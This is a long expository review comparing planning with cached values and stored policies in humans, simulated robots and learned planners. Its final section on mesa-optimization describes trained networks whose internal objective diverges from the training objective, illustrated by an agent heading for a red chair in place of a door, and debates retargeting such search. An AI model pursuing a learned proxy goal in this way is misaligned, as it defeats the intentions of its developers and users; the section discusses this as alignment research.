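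In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) used the new version to vary how often planning was useful. Each round started with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship flew to a red planet and the other to a purple one. Values are cached separately for each ship, so a player who has just found treasure on the red planet needs to plan to choose the right ship from the other pair. In the first 125 rounds, one group of students saw a different pair from the previous round 80% of the time, while the other group saw the same pair again 80% of the time. Both groups then played 125 rounds in which changes and repeats were equally common.

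In this second phase, the group that had switched more often planned more. The difference was fairly small (0.4 standard deviations), but nobody had told the students about the manipulation. The treasure drifted the same way for both groups, and only the starting points varied more in one. Varied situations can therefore encourage planning even when the objective doesn't change any faster.

In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (2019), people tended to plan more in more complex tasks, but relied on cached values when the task was both complex and uncertain.

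### Stored predictions and reused solutions

People who adjust to a new reward may be applying it to stored predictions, as an agent with a successor representation does, instead of searching. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* by comparing how people adjusted to changed rewards and to changed sequences of events.

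*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes a task of this kind. A person first learns two sequences of three pictures. For example, 1–2–3 might end in 10 points and 4–5–6 in 1 point. The experimenter then changes something but shows only the later parts of the sequences, starting from pictures 2 and 5. Finally, the person chooses between starting at picture 1 and starting at picture 4. In both conditions below, the right answer has changed from 1 to 4:

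| What changes | New experience | Planner | Successor representation | Cached values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 2–3 gives 1 point, 5–6 gives 10 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Sequence | 2–6 gives 1 point, 5–3 gives 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The successor representation fails in the second condition because it still predicts that picture 1 leads to picture 3. The person would have to see the whole sequence again from the start to correct that prediction. In two experiments, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted more readily to new rewards than to new sequences. They describe this reliance on old predictions as "a subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

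*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) points out that lever pressing and the two-step task require very little looking ahead and change only the rewards, so a successor representation is enough to explain the results. Goal-directed behaviour in these tasks therefore shows that the subject has some usable information about the outcomes of its actions, but not that it searches at the moment of choice.

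A brain might also update its cache before the choice. Cells in the hippocampus that respond to particular places fire again in sequence during rest and sleep, and Kool and colleagues discuss whether this replay could be a form of background planning. Some choices still seem to require fresh computation. For example, someone who has never tasted or heard of tea jelly can form an opinion about it from what they know of tea and jelly.

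*Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* (2025) reports that people relied less on stored predictions and more on planning in blocks of trials where their previous policy had become a poor guide to the rewards.

Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021) studied what people do when they get a new task. According to *Multitask learning over shared subspaces* (2021), the rewards depended on several features whose importance changed from task to task, like the prices of metal and glass in the truck example. People tended to apply policies they had learned for earlier tasks. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (2025) reports that generalized policy improvement, the truck's way of choosing among stored policies, can predict human behaviour when the tasks share an environment. This is evidence against the simple version of the hypothesis, because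 people managed with reused solutions even though the objective changed often.

### Failed attempts to create habits in people

If people switch from planning to caching as rats do, long training should make them insensitive to devaluation. Tricomi and colleagues reported this effect in 2009. They trained 31 people for either one or three days to press keys for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack more than the one-day group did.

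de Wit and colleagues then failed to find an effect of training in five experiments, two of which used Tricomi's task. In another, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists. One group had 6 training trials and the other 99. The experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students that this wrist was safe, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal for it. The longer training didn't produce stronger habits.

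Two later teams, led by Pool and Gera, also found no effect of training length in Tricomi's task. But many of their participants kept pressing for the devalued snack after only one day of training, and both teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that further training makes little difference. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suggest a simpler explanation, that some participants may still have wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later, which would make their pressing goal-directed.

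The researchers repeated the experiment with 107 people and money instead of food, so that pressing for the devalued outcome meant losing money. Training length again had no significant effect on how much people adjusted. A statistical grouping classed 31 of the 55 people trained for one day, and 40 of the 52 trained for three days, as adjusting strongly. The people who adjusted least also tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant, and the researchers found a similar relationship in the data from Pool's and Gera's teams. So at least some of the apparent habits were probably failures to devalue the reward.

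In contingency degradation, another test for habits, the experimenter leaves the reward as valuable as before but makes responding prevent its delivery. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) couldn't detect habits in people this way either (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues don't conclude that people lack habits. In experiments that force participants to respond very quickly, trained responses persist after they have stopped being useful, but the same people respond correctly when they have more time. This is the pattern we would expect from the time-limit test for search. A person can override a stale cached response by thinking, so a test without time pressure may not detect it.

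### Adjusting effort and evolving the ability to plan

These experiments measure how individuals divide their effort between methods they already have. When planning earned more, or when cached values tracked the rewards poorly, people shifted towards planning, at least relative to caching, within a session of a few hundred choices. This reveals little about why their brains can plan. An animal that plans more when its food changes value may have inherited the ability to plan from ancestors whose needs changed often, or from ancestors who faced varied terrain but always wanted the same things.

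Daw, Niv and Dayan argue that a brain with both systems would have an advantage because exact calculation is infeasible and each system approximates it better under different conditions. Selection for both is therefore plausible, but devaluing a rat's food doesn't test that idea. Differences between age groups don't settle the question either. Kool and colleagues cite a finding that children show virtually no planning in the two-step task and that planning develops through adolescence, but this could reflect growth in memory and attention rather than a change in how often children's goals vary.

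To test this directly, one could raise similar agents, some with fixed objectives and some with changing ones, and compare the decision methods they develop. This is hardly practical with rats over evolutionary time, but researchers can do it with artificial agents.

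## Simulated robots: planning with a learned model or using a stored policy

A planner and a stored policy can learn from the same recorded data, so researchers can change a simulated robot's objective and compare how well each performs. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. They trained one planner and five kinds of stored policy on 23 datasets from two navigation environments. The data contained observations and actions but no rewards. Because the researchers chose each agent's method, their results show how well each method handles a change, but not which method an agent would develop if its objectives kept changing.

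In the simpler environment, Two-Rooms, a dot moves around a 64 × 64 pixel picture divided in two by a wall with one door. The dot moves at most 2.45 pixels per step and has 200 steps to get within 1.4 pixels of a target in the other room.

### Searching with a learned world model

This planner has to learn what its actions do, whereas a route planner gets its graph from a map. An encoder network $h$ turns each picture into a vector called a latent state. A predictor network $f$ estimates the next latent state from the current one and an action. Training reduces the distance between the predicted vectors and the encoder's vectors for the pictures that followed. Extra terms in the training objective stop the encoder from giving every picture the same vector, which would reduce the prediction error to zero but leave the planner unable to tell states apart.

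To reach a target with picture $s_g$, the planner looks for the actions $a_0, \ldots, a_{H-1}$ with the lowest cost

$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert h(s_g) - \hat{z}_{t+1} \rVert, \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = f(\hat{z}_t, a_t), \quad \hat{z}_0 = h(s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the current picture. The cost is low if the predicted states get close to the target quickly and stay there. An action can be a step of any length in any direction, so the planner can't list every plan. It uses a sampling method called model predictive path integral control (MPPI):

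1. Make 500 variants of the current plan by adding random noise.
2. Run each variant through the predictor and compute its cost.
3. Average the variants, giving each a weight proportional to $e^{-C/\lambda}$, where a smaller $\lambda$ favours the cheapest ones more strongly.
4. Execute the first action, look at the new picture and plan again.

With $\lambda$ = 1, two variants with costs of 2 and 4 would get weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

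*Model predictive control*, which means executing only the start of a plan before replanning, limits the damage from prediction errors. If the predictor were off by 0.1 pixels per step, always in the same direction, its estimate would be off by 1.6 pixels after 16 steps, which is enough to miss the target. Replanning from a new picture after every step keeps that error from building up in the real path.

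Four of the stored policies are goal-conditioned and take a picture of the target as an extra input. They learn mostly from pairs of states in the same recording, with the later state as the goal. The simplest, GCBC, copies the recorded action. GCIQL learns values for state–goal pairs, CRL learns which states can be reached from which, and HIQL uses one policy to choose intermediate targets and another to reach them. The fifth is HILP, the zero-shot method whose latent distances reflect the number of steps between states. It learns to move in any given direction through its latent space.

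### Success with good and poor data

Sobal and colleagues measured these success rates in Two-Rooms, with 3 million recorded steps in each dataset:

| Method | Good data | No recorded trips through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |

Every stored policy beat the planner when the data were good. The researchers suggest that the planner benefits less from well-chosen trajectories because it learns only what actions do, while a policy can also learn which actions bring good results.

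For the last column, every recording stayed within one room, so the goal-conditioned policies had no training examples with a start and a goal in different rooms, and they mostly failed. The planner did somewhat better, but HILP still reached every target, so an agent doesn't need runtime search to combine pieces of separate recordings. The results were similar when each recording lasted only 16 steps, although the longest trips take about 90. With only a few thousand recorded steps in total, the planner did best, at almost 50%, while HILP needed more data than the other stored policies.

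The planner took 13.44 seconds to complete a 200-step episode, about 100 times as long as the GCIQL policy, which took 0.12 seconds. Each decision took the planner 67 milliseconds and the policy 0.6. Unlike search on the small grid, this search needs a trained world model, so only the difference in training time counts towards the break-even point. If the policy took an hour longer to train than the world model, its faster decisions would make up for that hour in about 270 episodes. The target could change in every episode, because the policy takes it as an input.

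### Avoiding instead of reaching

Sobal and colleagues then changed the task without further training. A second dot pursued the agent along the shortest path, and the agent had to stay at least 1.4 pixels away from it for 100 steps. For the planner, the researchers only had to reverse the sign of the cost, so that it looked for actions that took the agent far from the pursuer. For HILP, they reversed the direction of movement in its latent space. The planner escaped more successfully and ended up further from the pursuer.

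This is good evidence that search can accept a new objective at once, but the planner was compared only with HILP. The four goal-conditioned policies couldn't be tested on the task because their input can only specify a state to reach. The comparison also didn't include a forward-backward agent, which can accept negative rewards for places near a pursuer. A stored policy with an extra input for "reach" or "avoid" could perhaps have learned both tasks, but its designer would have had to think of avoidance before training, while the planner's designer could decide on it afterwards.

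In another test, the researchers trained the agents on 5, 10, 20 or 40 small mazes and evaluated them on mazes with different walls. Only the planner generalised well, and it did so even after training on just five mazes. All the methods scored between 97% and 100% when they trained and tested on one maze, so the mazes themselves weren't too hard for the stored policies. The result suggests that learned predictions can carry over to unfamiliar surroundings better than learned actions do. It is weaker evidence about changing objectives than the chase is, because the walls changed but the objective was still to reach a given target. Sobal and colleagues also caution that both environments are much simpler than a physical robot's.

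### Learning to improve a plan

A network can also learn to do part of the search. Marino and colleagues trained one to revise a proposed action over several rounds, a method called *iterative amortization*. The extra rounds could improve the actions only a little in evaluation, as the finished policies' small amortization gaps suggest. But they let the network find two different good actions for a four-legged robot in the same situation, depending on where its revisions started.

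However, the stronger optimizer was also better at finding actions whose estimated value was too high, which distorted further training. Marino and colleagues averaged two value estimates and subtracted a penalty proportional to their standard deviation. If the estimates are 10 and 14, the average is 12 and the standard deviation is 2, so the usual penalty of one standard deviation gives 10. For the iterative optimizer, they raised the penalty to 2.5 standard deviations, which gives 7.

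*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) applies iterative amortization to whole plans. It uses LeWorldModel, an existing latent world model that learns from images, and keeps it fixed. LePlanner proposes five blocks of five actions each and runs them through the world model. It then compares the predicted states with the goal and corrects all five blocks together. It runs the first proposal and three corrected versions through the model, so each plan takes 4 × 5 = 20 predictions.

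They compared it with the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), a sampling search that draws a batch of plans, keeps the best ones and draws the next batch from around them. With 300 plans per batch, 30 batches and five blocks per plan, CEM makes 45,000 predictions. The saving in actual time was smaller but still large:

| Task | LePlanner's success, replanning after one block / five blocks | How many times faster than CEM, one block / five blocks |
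|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 100% / 100% | 49 / 17 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) | 94% / 88% | 36 / 7 |
| Moving an arm to a given pose | 100% / 100% | 18 / 4 |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | 82% / 92% | 9 / 3 |

The success rates are less precise than they look, because each comes from 50 episodes. Bansal and colleagues' headline figure for PushT is 98%, but they disclose that this was the best result from eleven random sets of test tasks, which averaged 94.5%. CEM succeeded 34% of the time on PushT when it replanned after every block and 90% when it executed all five blocks before replanning. When each method uses the schedule that suits it, LePlanner succeeds 94% of the time and CEM 90%, a difference of two episodes. LePlanner roughly matched CEM on this task with far less computation.

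Replanning more often should normally help, but it hurt an earlier version of LePlanner, and the researchers traced the problem to its objective. That version scored a plan only by the distance to the goal at the end of the fifth block. Each time it replanned, the deadline moved one block later, so it kept approaching the goal without arriving and succeeded in only 52% of episodes. The researchers fixed this by scoring the distance at the time the goal had occurred in the recorded data.

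In an outside test reported in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, Chen (2026) found that LePlanner solved all 16 PushT scenes with 5.7 seconds of planning in total, while a version of CEM solved 2 in 49.3 seconds. The comparison put the search at a disadvantage because it scored only the final distance and replanned after every block, so it may have had the same deadline problem. Chen also couldn't rule out that the released models had been trained on these scenes.

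LePlanner accepts a new goal image immediately, but it is less flexible than search. It uses a cost function only during training, so a user can't reverse the function's sign at runtime to set up a chase. A task like that would probably require retraining, and the original training took about 89 minutes on a laptop.

The published settings allow a rough estimate of how many plans a robot must make before that training saves computation. Training used 20,000 batches of 128 examples with 20 predictions each, or about 51 million predictions, which is as many as CEM would use for about 1,140 plans. Computing gradients through the predictions might triple the computation, raising the estimate to about 3,400 plans, not counting LePlanner's own network. A robot that works all day would easily make that many plans for an objective such as "reach the pictured state", but not for an unusual request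 that somebody makes once.

Extra computation at runtime also helps LePlanner only up to a point. It made three corrections in training. When the researchers let it make more, the predicted cost kept falling through the fifth correction and rose from the sixth onward. CEM isn't trained for a particular number of iterations, but it too can do worse with more computation.

### When more search makes plans worse

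A search returns the plan that its world model scores best. Suppose plan A has a true and predicted cost of 5, while plan B has a true cost of 8 but a predicted cost of 4. If a short search finds only A, the robot executes A. If a longer search also finds B, the robot executes B because its predicted cost is lower, and gets a worse result. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this as a general risk with imperfect models, in addition to the growth of small errors when each prediction feeds into the next.

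Chen looked for this effect on PushT with a small network that improves plans step by step. The network replayed the first ten commands of an episode, updated its next plan 4, 8 or 12 times, and then updated every later plan 8 times. With these three settings, it succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of the 16 cases, respectively. In one case, the plan after 4 updates had a predicted cost of 19.7 and led to success, while the plan after 12 had a predicted cost of 10.3 and led to failure. Extra updates didn't turn any failure into a success. But all the changes in outcome came from one of the eight scenes, and Chen couldn't tell whether the cause was the world model, the cost function or the later decisions.

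In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of planner and task. For each, they looked for a smaller search budget that did about as well as the standard one, then checked it on 100 new episodes. On average, 30% of the standard budget was enough, though the amount needed ranged from 3.3% to 80%. In 14 of the 16 combinations, success fell by no more than two percentage points.

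INTACT, a planner that starts its search from a learned policy's suggestions, reached its target with a simulated arm in 85% of episodes when it used its full search budget. With 3.3% of that budget, a single round of candidates, it succeeded in every episode, so most of the skill probably came from the policy. Without such a policy, LeWorldModel's planner needed 80% of its budget on the same task.

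Prediction errors matter more when the environment changes. In *JEPA-TTT* (2026), a world model predicted a higher reward for the worse of two plans after the dynamics changed. The experimenters then trained the predictor on new experience while keeping the reward estimates fixed, and the better plan ranked first again. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) reports that adding one constant shift to the original model's predictions recovered 91% of the planning improvement from this kind of training. These agents had a correct objective throughout, but more search with the uncorrected model could have made them more confident in the wrong plan.

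Researchers disagree about how much prediction errors explain failures on distant goals. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) attributes these failures to errors that build up over many one-step predictions. Its alternative, a model that can predict several steps at once, raised success from 36% to 68% on two-room tasks with goals 100 steps away. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) argues that the predictions are good enough and the planner's cost function is at fault. In a reproduction of LeWorldModel, the error in predictions 5 steps ahead was 7% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and this rose to only 19% at 75 steps. The planner used predictions only up to 25 steps ahead, even for goals 100 steps away.

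A test in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) favours the second explanation. It compared three trained copies of LeWorldModel whose one-step prediction errors differed by up to a factor of seven. The more accurate copies did better on nearby goals. On distant goals, the least accurate copy did best by a wide margin, and the other two ended up further from the goal than random actions did. Better predictions alone may therefore not be enough, though a test of three copies of one model on one task doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant.

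The two rooms suggest why. If the goal is just behind the wall, the agent has to walk away from the goal to reach the door. A planner that looks 25 steps ahead and minimises something like straight-line distance may stay by the wall, even if its predictions are accurate. HILP's distance counts steps, so it includes the detour. A\* and AlphaZero handle the same difficulty with a stored estimate of what lies beyond the search. That estimate has to suit the objective, so a short-horizon search is only as easy to retarget as the estimate it uses.

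Singh also found that success rates for this model mean little without the test settings. The developers' own copy reached 84% of goals 25 steps away when given 50 steps, but 14% of goals 100 steps away when given 150.

### Learning when to plan

An agent can learn when to search. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) studied games that continue while the agent plans. They gave an AlphaZero-style program an additional small network that decides how long to search. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the search can last one to four frames, with 32 simulations per frame. Until it finishes, the program's policy network chooses the moves.

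The agents with learned timing outscored those with the best fixed search length by 45.6 to 27.6 in Tetris, 2,370 to 2,149 in Pac-Man, and 16.5 to 14.9 in Snake. Every setting used the same average amount of search per frame, so the gain came from searching at better moments. The agent reacted quickly when a ghost was close in Pac-Man and planned longer when the Tetris board was crowded. In Hex and Go with a limited clock, it searched less when it had less time. Without retraining, the agents scored nearly as well as in simulation when the game ran on one graphics card and the search on another.

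Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, gave their agents a stored policy and an A\* planner with three search depths. The policy had learned to imitate the planner on half of the tasks. Each action took one unit of time, and planning took an extra half unit for each step of depth. A controller, trained by reinforcement learning, chose between them. It could see the distance to the goal, its own recent choices and how uncertain the policy was, which the researchers measured with four copies of the policy network. The average time per episode was:

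| Task | Learned choice | Best fixed search depth | Stored policy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 44.7 | 133.0 |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 27.2 | 135.2 |
| Moving a robot arm around obstacles | 12.2 | 30.0 | 132.4 |
| Maze | 19.3 | 24.5 | 56.2 |
| Open navigation | 39.6 | 41.2 | 140.8 |

The agents planned less when the penalty for planning was higher or when the policy covered more of the tasks, and they stopped planning when it covered all of them. Random disturbances also reduced planning, especially long plans, because the agents carried out each plan without checking the results along the way. In a further experiment on three of the tasks, the policy kept learning from the planner's actions. The agents gradually shifted from planning to the stored policy until they no longer planned, much as rats' behavior can become habitual when the reward is stable.

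This supports the claim that lasting tasks favour a cache. Neither study tested whether agents return to planning when their objectives change, and both gave the planner an exact world model. The uncertainty signal might not be enough to trigger that return. It can detect an unfamiliar maze, but if the policy's input doesn't include the objective, all four networks will still output the old action with high confidence after the objective changes. The controller would need another sign of the change, such as a lack of progress towards the new goal.

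## The argument that varied tasks select for internal search

In most of the earlier cases, programmers wrote the procedure that compares options, while training gave AlphaZero its heuristics and the simulated robots their world models. Some AI safety researchers argue that training can also produce the search procedure, without a designer choosing it, if the network has to handle enough different situations.

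### Mesa-optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches through options for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

Training is a search over the possible settings of a network's weights. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimizer* and its scoring rule the *base objective*. If the trained network also searches, it is a *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word for "below"), and the standard it uses to score its options is its *mesa-objective*. Mesa-optimization is internal search with the extra requirement that the network represents its objective explicitly.

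The mesa-objective can differ from the base objective. Suppose an agent trains in mazes where every door is red, and gets a reward for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in all of these mazes, so the reward doesn't select between them. In a maze with blue doors and a red chair, an agent that plans well but aims to reach something red will walk efficiently to the chair. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making the mesa-objective match the base objective the *inner alignment problem*.

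### A budget of bits

"Risks from Learned Optimization" measures optimization in bits to explain when training would produce a mesa-optimizer. Each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Training can apply $P$ bits in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The network has to succeed in $N$ instances of its task, each of which needs a completely different policy.

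Bits that tune the network's heuristics have to be divided among the $N$ instances. Alternatively, training can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a procedure that searches with $x$ bits at runtime. The network can then apply all $x$ bits to whichever instance it meets. Each instance therefore receives

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits, and the model assumes that training finds the $x$ that makes this total as large as possible.

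Suppose $P$ = 100 and $f(x) = x^2$. The total is highest at $x = N/2$, until the search uses up the whole budget at $x$ = 10:

| Instances | Best x | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 26 | 25 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With 20 instances, going from 9 bits of search to 10 takes 100 − 81 = 19 training bits. If used for tuning instead, those bits would give each instance 0.95 bits, so the extra bit of search is slightly better. With only one instance, the same step would give up 19 bits of tuning to gain one bit of search.

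Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with evolution. Plants follow fairly simple policies because evolution had to divide its optimization across a very wide range of conditions. Animals with nervous systems can do some of the optimization themselves when they meet a new situation.

### Weak points of the toy model

The model's prediction depends heavily on the assumption that the instances have nothing in common except that search helps in all of them. Suppose instead that a quarter of the tuning is useful everywhere and only the rest has to be divided. Each instance then receives

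$$(P - f(x))\left(\frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4N}\right) + x$$

With 20 instances, the best $x$ drops from 10 to about 1.7, and never exceeds 2 no matter how large $N$ becomes. Real tasks, however, usually share structure. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper, pointed out that the language model GPT-2 did well on many tasks with the same prediction policy. The forward-backward networks for simulated robots also use one set of stored predictions for many rewards.

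The number of bits needed to build the search may also depend on the number of instances. Hubinger and colleagues assumed in a footnote that it mostly doesn't, because a search algorithm looks the same in any environment. Another commenter called this plainly false for realistic optimizers, which need knowledge of their domain to be efficient. For example, finding the longest path through a network is hard in general but easy if the network has one-way links and no loops. Hubinger agreed that the number of bits varies but expected the variation to be small. If it instead rose in proportion to $N$, as $f(x) = Nx^2$, the best $x$ would stay at 0.5 for up to 400 instances and then fall, because building a search with $x = 0.5$ would take more than the 100 bits available.

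How much more training is needed as tasks become more varied probably depends on the world model. A search can generalise only if the agent knows its options, can predict their results and can score them. AlphaZero was given the exact rules of chess, but a network that learns to search must also learn to predict the results of its actions. In Sobal and colleagues' experiments, a learned planner handled new mazes after training on only five, so the training needed needn't rise much when all the instances obey the same physics. If every instance had different physics, the network would have to learn many world models.

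The formula also leaves out the computation that runtime search requires. Without guidance, $x$ bits of search means trying about $2^x$ candidates, or about 1,000 for 10 bits. Subtracting 0.01 bits for each candidate lowers the best $x$ for 20 instances from 10 to about 6. Hubinger and colleagues accept this point and expect a penalty on running time to favour heuristics computed in advance. They also note that developers of many models spend far more computation on training than on running them.

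The model also does not show that training can reach the best $x$. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network in small steps that each improve its score. Half of a search procedure may be useless, in which case no series of small improvements leads to a complete one. Hubinger and colleagues raise this difficulty too, but the formula leaves it out.

The model's biggest limitation for the question of changing objectives is that $N$ counts instances of any kind. A new maze and a new goal each add one to $N$ if they need a new policy. The model could therefore predict a lot of internal search in a network that always has the same objective, such as winning at chess. It doesn't cover whether anyone could give that search a different objective. When the objective does vary, the network needs the current one as part of its input, and a goal-conditioned policy can use that input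 without searching, especially if the goals share structure.

The core of the argument still holds for some tasks. One commenter described a game in which players take turns adding an A or a B to a string of characters. After each turn, a function called SHA-256 replaces the string with a scrambled version, and after ten turns the first bit of the result decides the winner. From a random starting string, there is no known pattern for a heuristic to exploit, so a player has to try the possible continuations. A critic who thought heuristics could reach any level of performance conceded this case. The critic maintained the claim for "realistic" tasks but admitted having no definition of them.

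### Retargeting the search

If a trained network contained a general search procedure, researchers might be able to change what it searches for. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Researchers would find the network's internal concept of the desired target, such as what the user intends, then find the search procedure and connect its goal input to that concept.

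Wentworth's proposal would solve the inner alignment problem by setting the mesa-objective directly. People would still have to choose a good target. The proposal also assumes that the network's concept of that target is close enough to the human one, and that its search can be given a new goal.

The safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the systems people care about will contain such a search. With 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, a model can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but then most of its skill lies in which plans it generates. Changing how it compares those plans wouldn't help much if they all served the old goal.

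Wentworth replied that Shah was describing guess-and-check, which is only one kind of search. A\*, for example, extends partial routes instead of comparing complete ones. Shah answered that powerful A\* heuristics are specific to a setting and a goal, so changing the goal would mean changing the heuristic too.

### Whether heuristics carry over to new goals

Wentworth's follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), describes *problem relaxation*, a way of generating heuristics for any goal. The searcher ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains and uses the answer as a guide to the full problem. Ignoring the walls of a maze, for example, gives the straight-line distance to the exit. Someone with little free time can plan a shopping trip by looking for a gap in their calendar before choosing a shop.

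Wentworth also argued that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. A person with a full calendar should check it first whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a workout. Straight-line distance is a useful heuristic for most pairs of places on a map, though Wentworth notes that it is little use for unrelated tasks such as moderating online debates.

Road navigation supports part of each position. Straight-line distance hardly speeds up search on real road networks, but the distances stored in a contraction hierarchy guide it much better and work for every destination. Building the hierarchy takes a lot of computation, though, and it serves only one type of goal, reaching a place while minimizing a total such as travel time. So a heuristic can be both powerful and general within a family of similar goals. Neither the maze nor the road network shows that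 this is possible across very different goals.

A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gave the chess engine Stockfish as a counterexample. Suppose somebody wants Stockfish to maximise the number of pawns it has left after 40 moves instead of winning. (The commenter's version counts the most pawns the player ever has, which is always the eight they start with.) The engine's rules and basic tree search would still work, but its evaluation of positions wouldn't, and its tables of solved endgames would need recomputing.

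The old evaluation would often mislead the search. A knight is worth about three pawns, so the usual piece values count giving up two pawns to win a knight as a gain of one point. Under the new goal, this trade is a loss of two. An engine that kept its old evaluation would search such trades closely and might discard a quiet move that saves both pawns.

Relaxation does provide a heuristic for the new goal. If the searcher ignores all future captures and promotions, the number of pawns it will keep is the number it has now. This estimate is never too low, since pawns don't come back, so it could safely guide a search for the most pawns. But it doesn't show which pawns are in danger. An engine that used it would play legally and improve with more search, but it would be much weaker at keeping pawns than Stockfish is at winning. Training a proper evaluation would be a new project, like the retraining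 DeepMind did when it counted stalemate as a win.

The commenter thought this kind of specialisation would make systems many times faster, so general-purpose systems couldn't compete. Another participant replied that specialised systems wouldn't be the general AI that causes most of the risk. A third thought that people could retarget all the relevant systems, which would then do well enough even if they were less efficient. The lost efficiency therefore matters more if the retargeted systems have to compete with specialised ones.

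Beren Millidge, who compared planning with amortization in the 2020 paper with Seth, later described a range of designs rather than two opposites. In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), Millidge argues that an agent with a fully interchangeable goal must learn and keep information that its present goal doesn't require. An agent built for one task can discard that information and run with fewer resources. This fits the Stockfish example and implies that the range of goals a system must serve determines how much generality is worthwhile.

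### One final goal and many subgoals

Shah then asked why a network with one fixed goal would learn a general search. If the goal never changes, gradient descent can build goal-specific shortcuts into every part of the search, and these shortcuts will improve the network's score.

Wentworth answered that the subgoals change even when the final goal doesn't. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a search might look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. The same procedure can find all three routes if it takes the start and end points as inputs. A network that breaks problems down this way needs a retargetable search to solve its own subproblems. People could then change the final goal, and the network could set subgoals for the new one.

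Shah had been imagining a network that ran one large search for one goal, but accepted that Wentworth's architecture was plausible. The efficiency objection didn't clearly apply to that architecture. Shah still expected real systems to rely more on specialised knowledge, with search in a minor role, and expected further problems in working out where the network stores its concepts.

The argument from subgoals is the most relevant here because it shows how an agent with a fixed objective could face frequently changing objectives internally. But it doesn't show that the agent needs search to achieve them. In HIQL, a method for simulated navigation, one stored policy keeps setting new targets for another, and neither searches. An agent's subgoals also come from a limited family. A chess player's subgoals, for example, are all useful for winning. A network could cache good responses to that family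 without being able to pursue an unrelated goal.

Wentworth and Shah disagreed about people as well. Wentworth described a colleague whose tasks included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and moderating online debates. Someone who can do all of these must have a general ability to plan for new goals, and Wentworth thought that a person with complete access to the brain could probably redirect that ability. Shah didn't expect this to be easy. Wentworth conceded that most people rely on cached responses most of the time, and the experiments on habits and planning suggest the same. Flexible behaviour is evidence that people can use new goals, but it doesn't show whether the brain has one search procedure whose goal someone could replace.

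### Unfamiliar situations

In a comment on Wentworth's follow-up, Thane Ruthenis suggested another pressure towards search. Agents in the real world often meet situations where no memorised response is even close to correct. If failure is fatal, only agents that can work out a new response will survive. Ruthenis suspected that human intelligence developed because our ancestors had to cope with entire environments that were new to them.

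Ruthenis's argument is a good reason to expect flexible behaviour, but it supports search only where stored knowledge doesn't generalise. For example, a network trained on Stockfish's evaluations solved most unfamiliar chess puzzles without tree search. Success in unfamiliar situations can also affect which network training produces only if training includes those situations or similar ones. The argument is therefore stronger for evolution over many changing environments than for a network trained on one narrow task. It also concerns new circumstances rather than new objectives, since survival is the goal in every environment.

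### Short programs and fixed computation

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on varied tasks. The instructions for one very long maze might list thousands of turns, but a program that finds a path through any maze is short. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce the general program even when it uses only one maze. Wentworth gave a version of this argument for neural networks. A policy that needs fewer parameters leaves the rest free to vary, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one of them.

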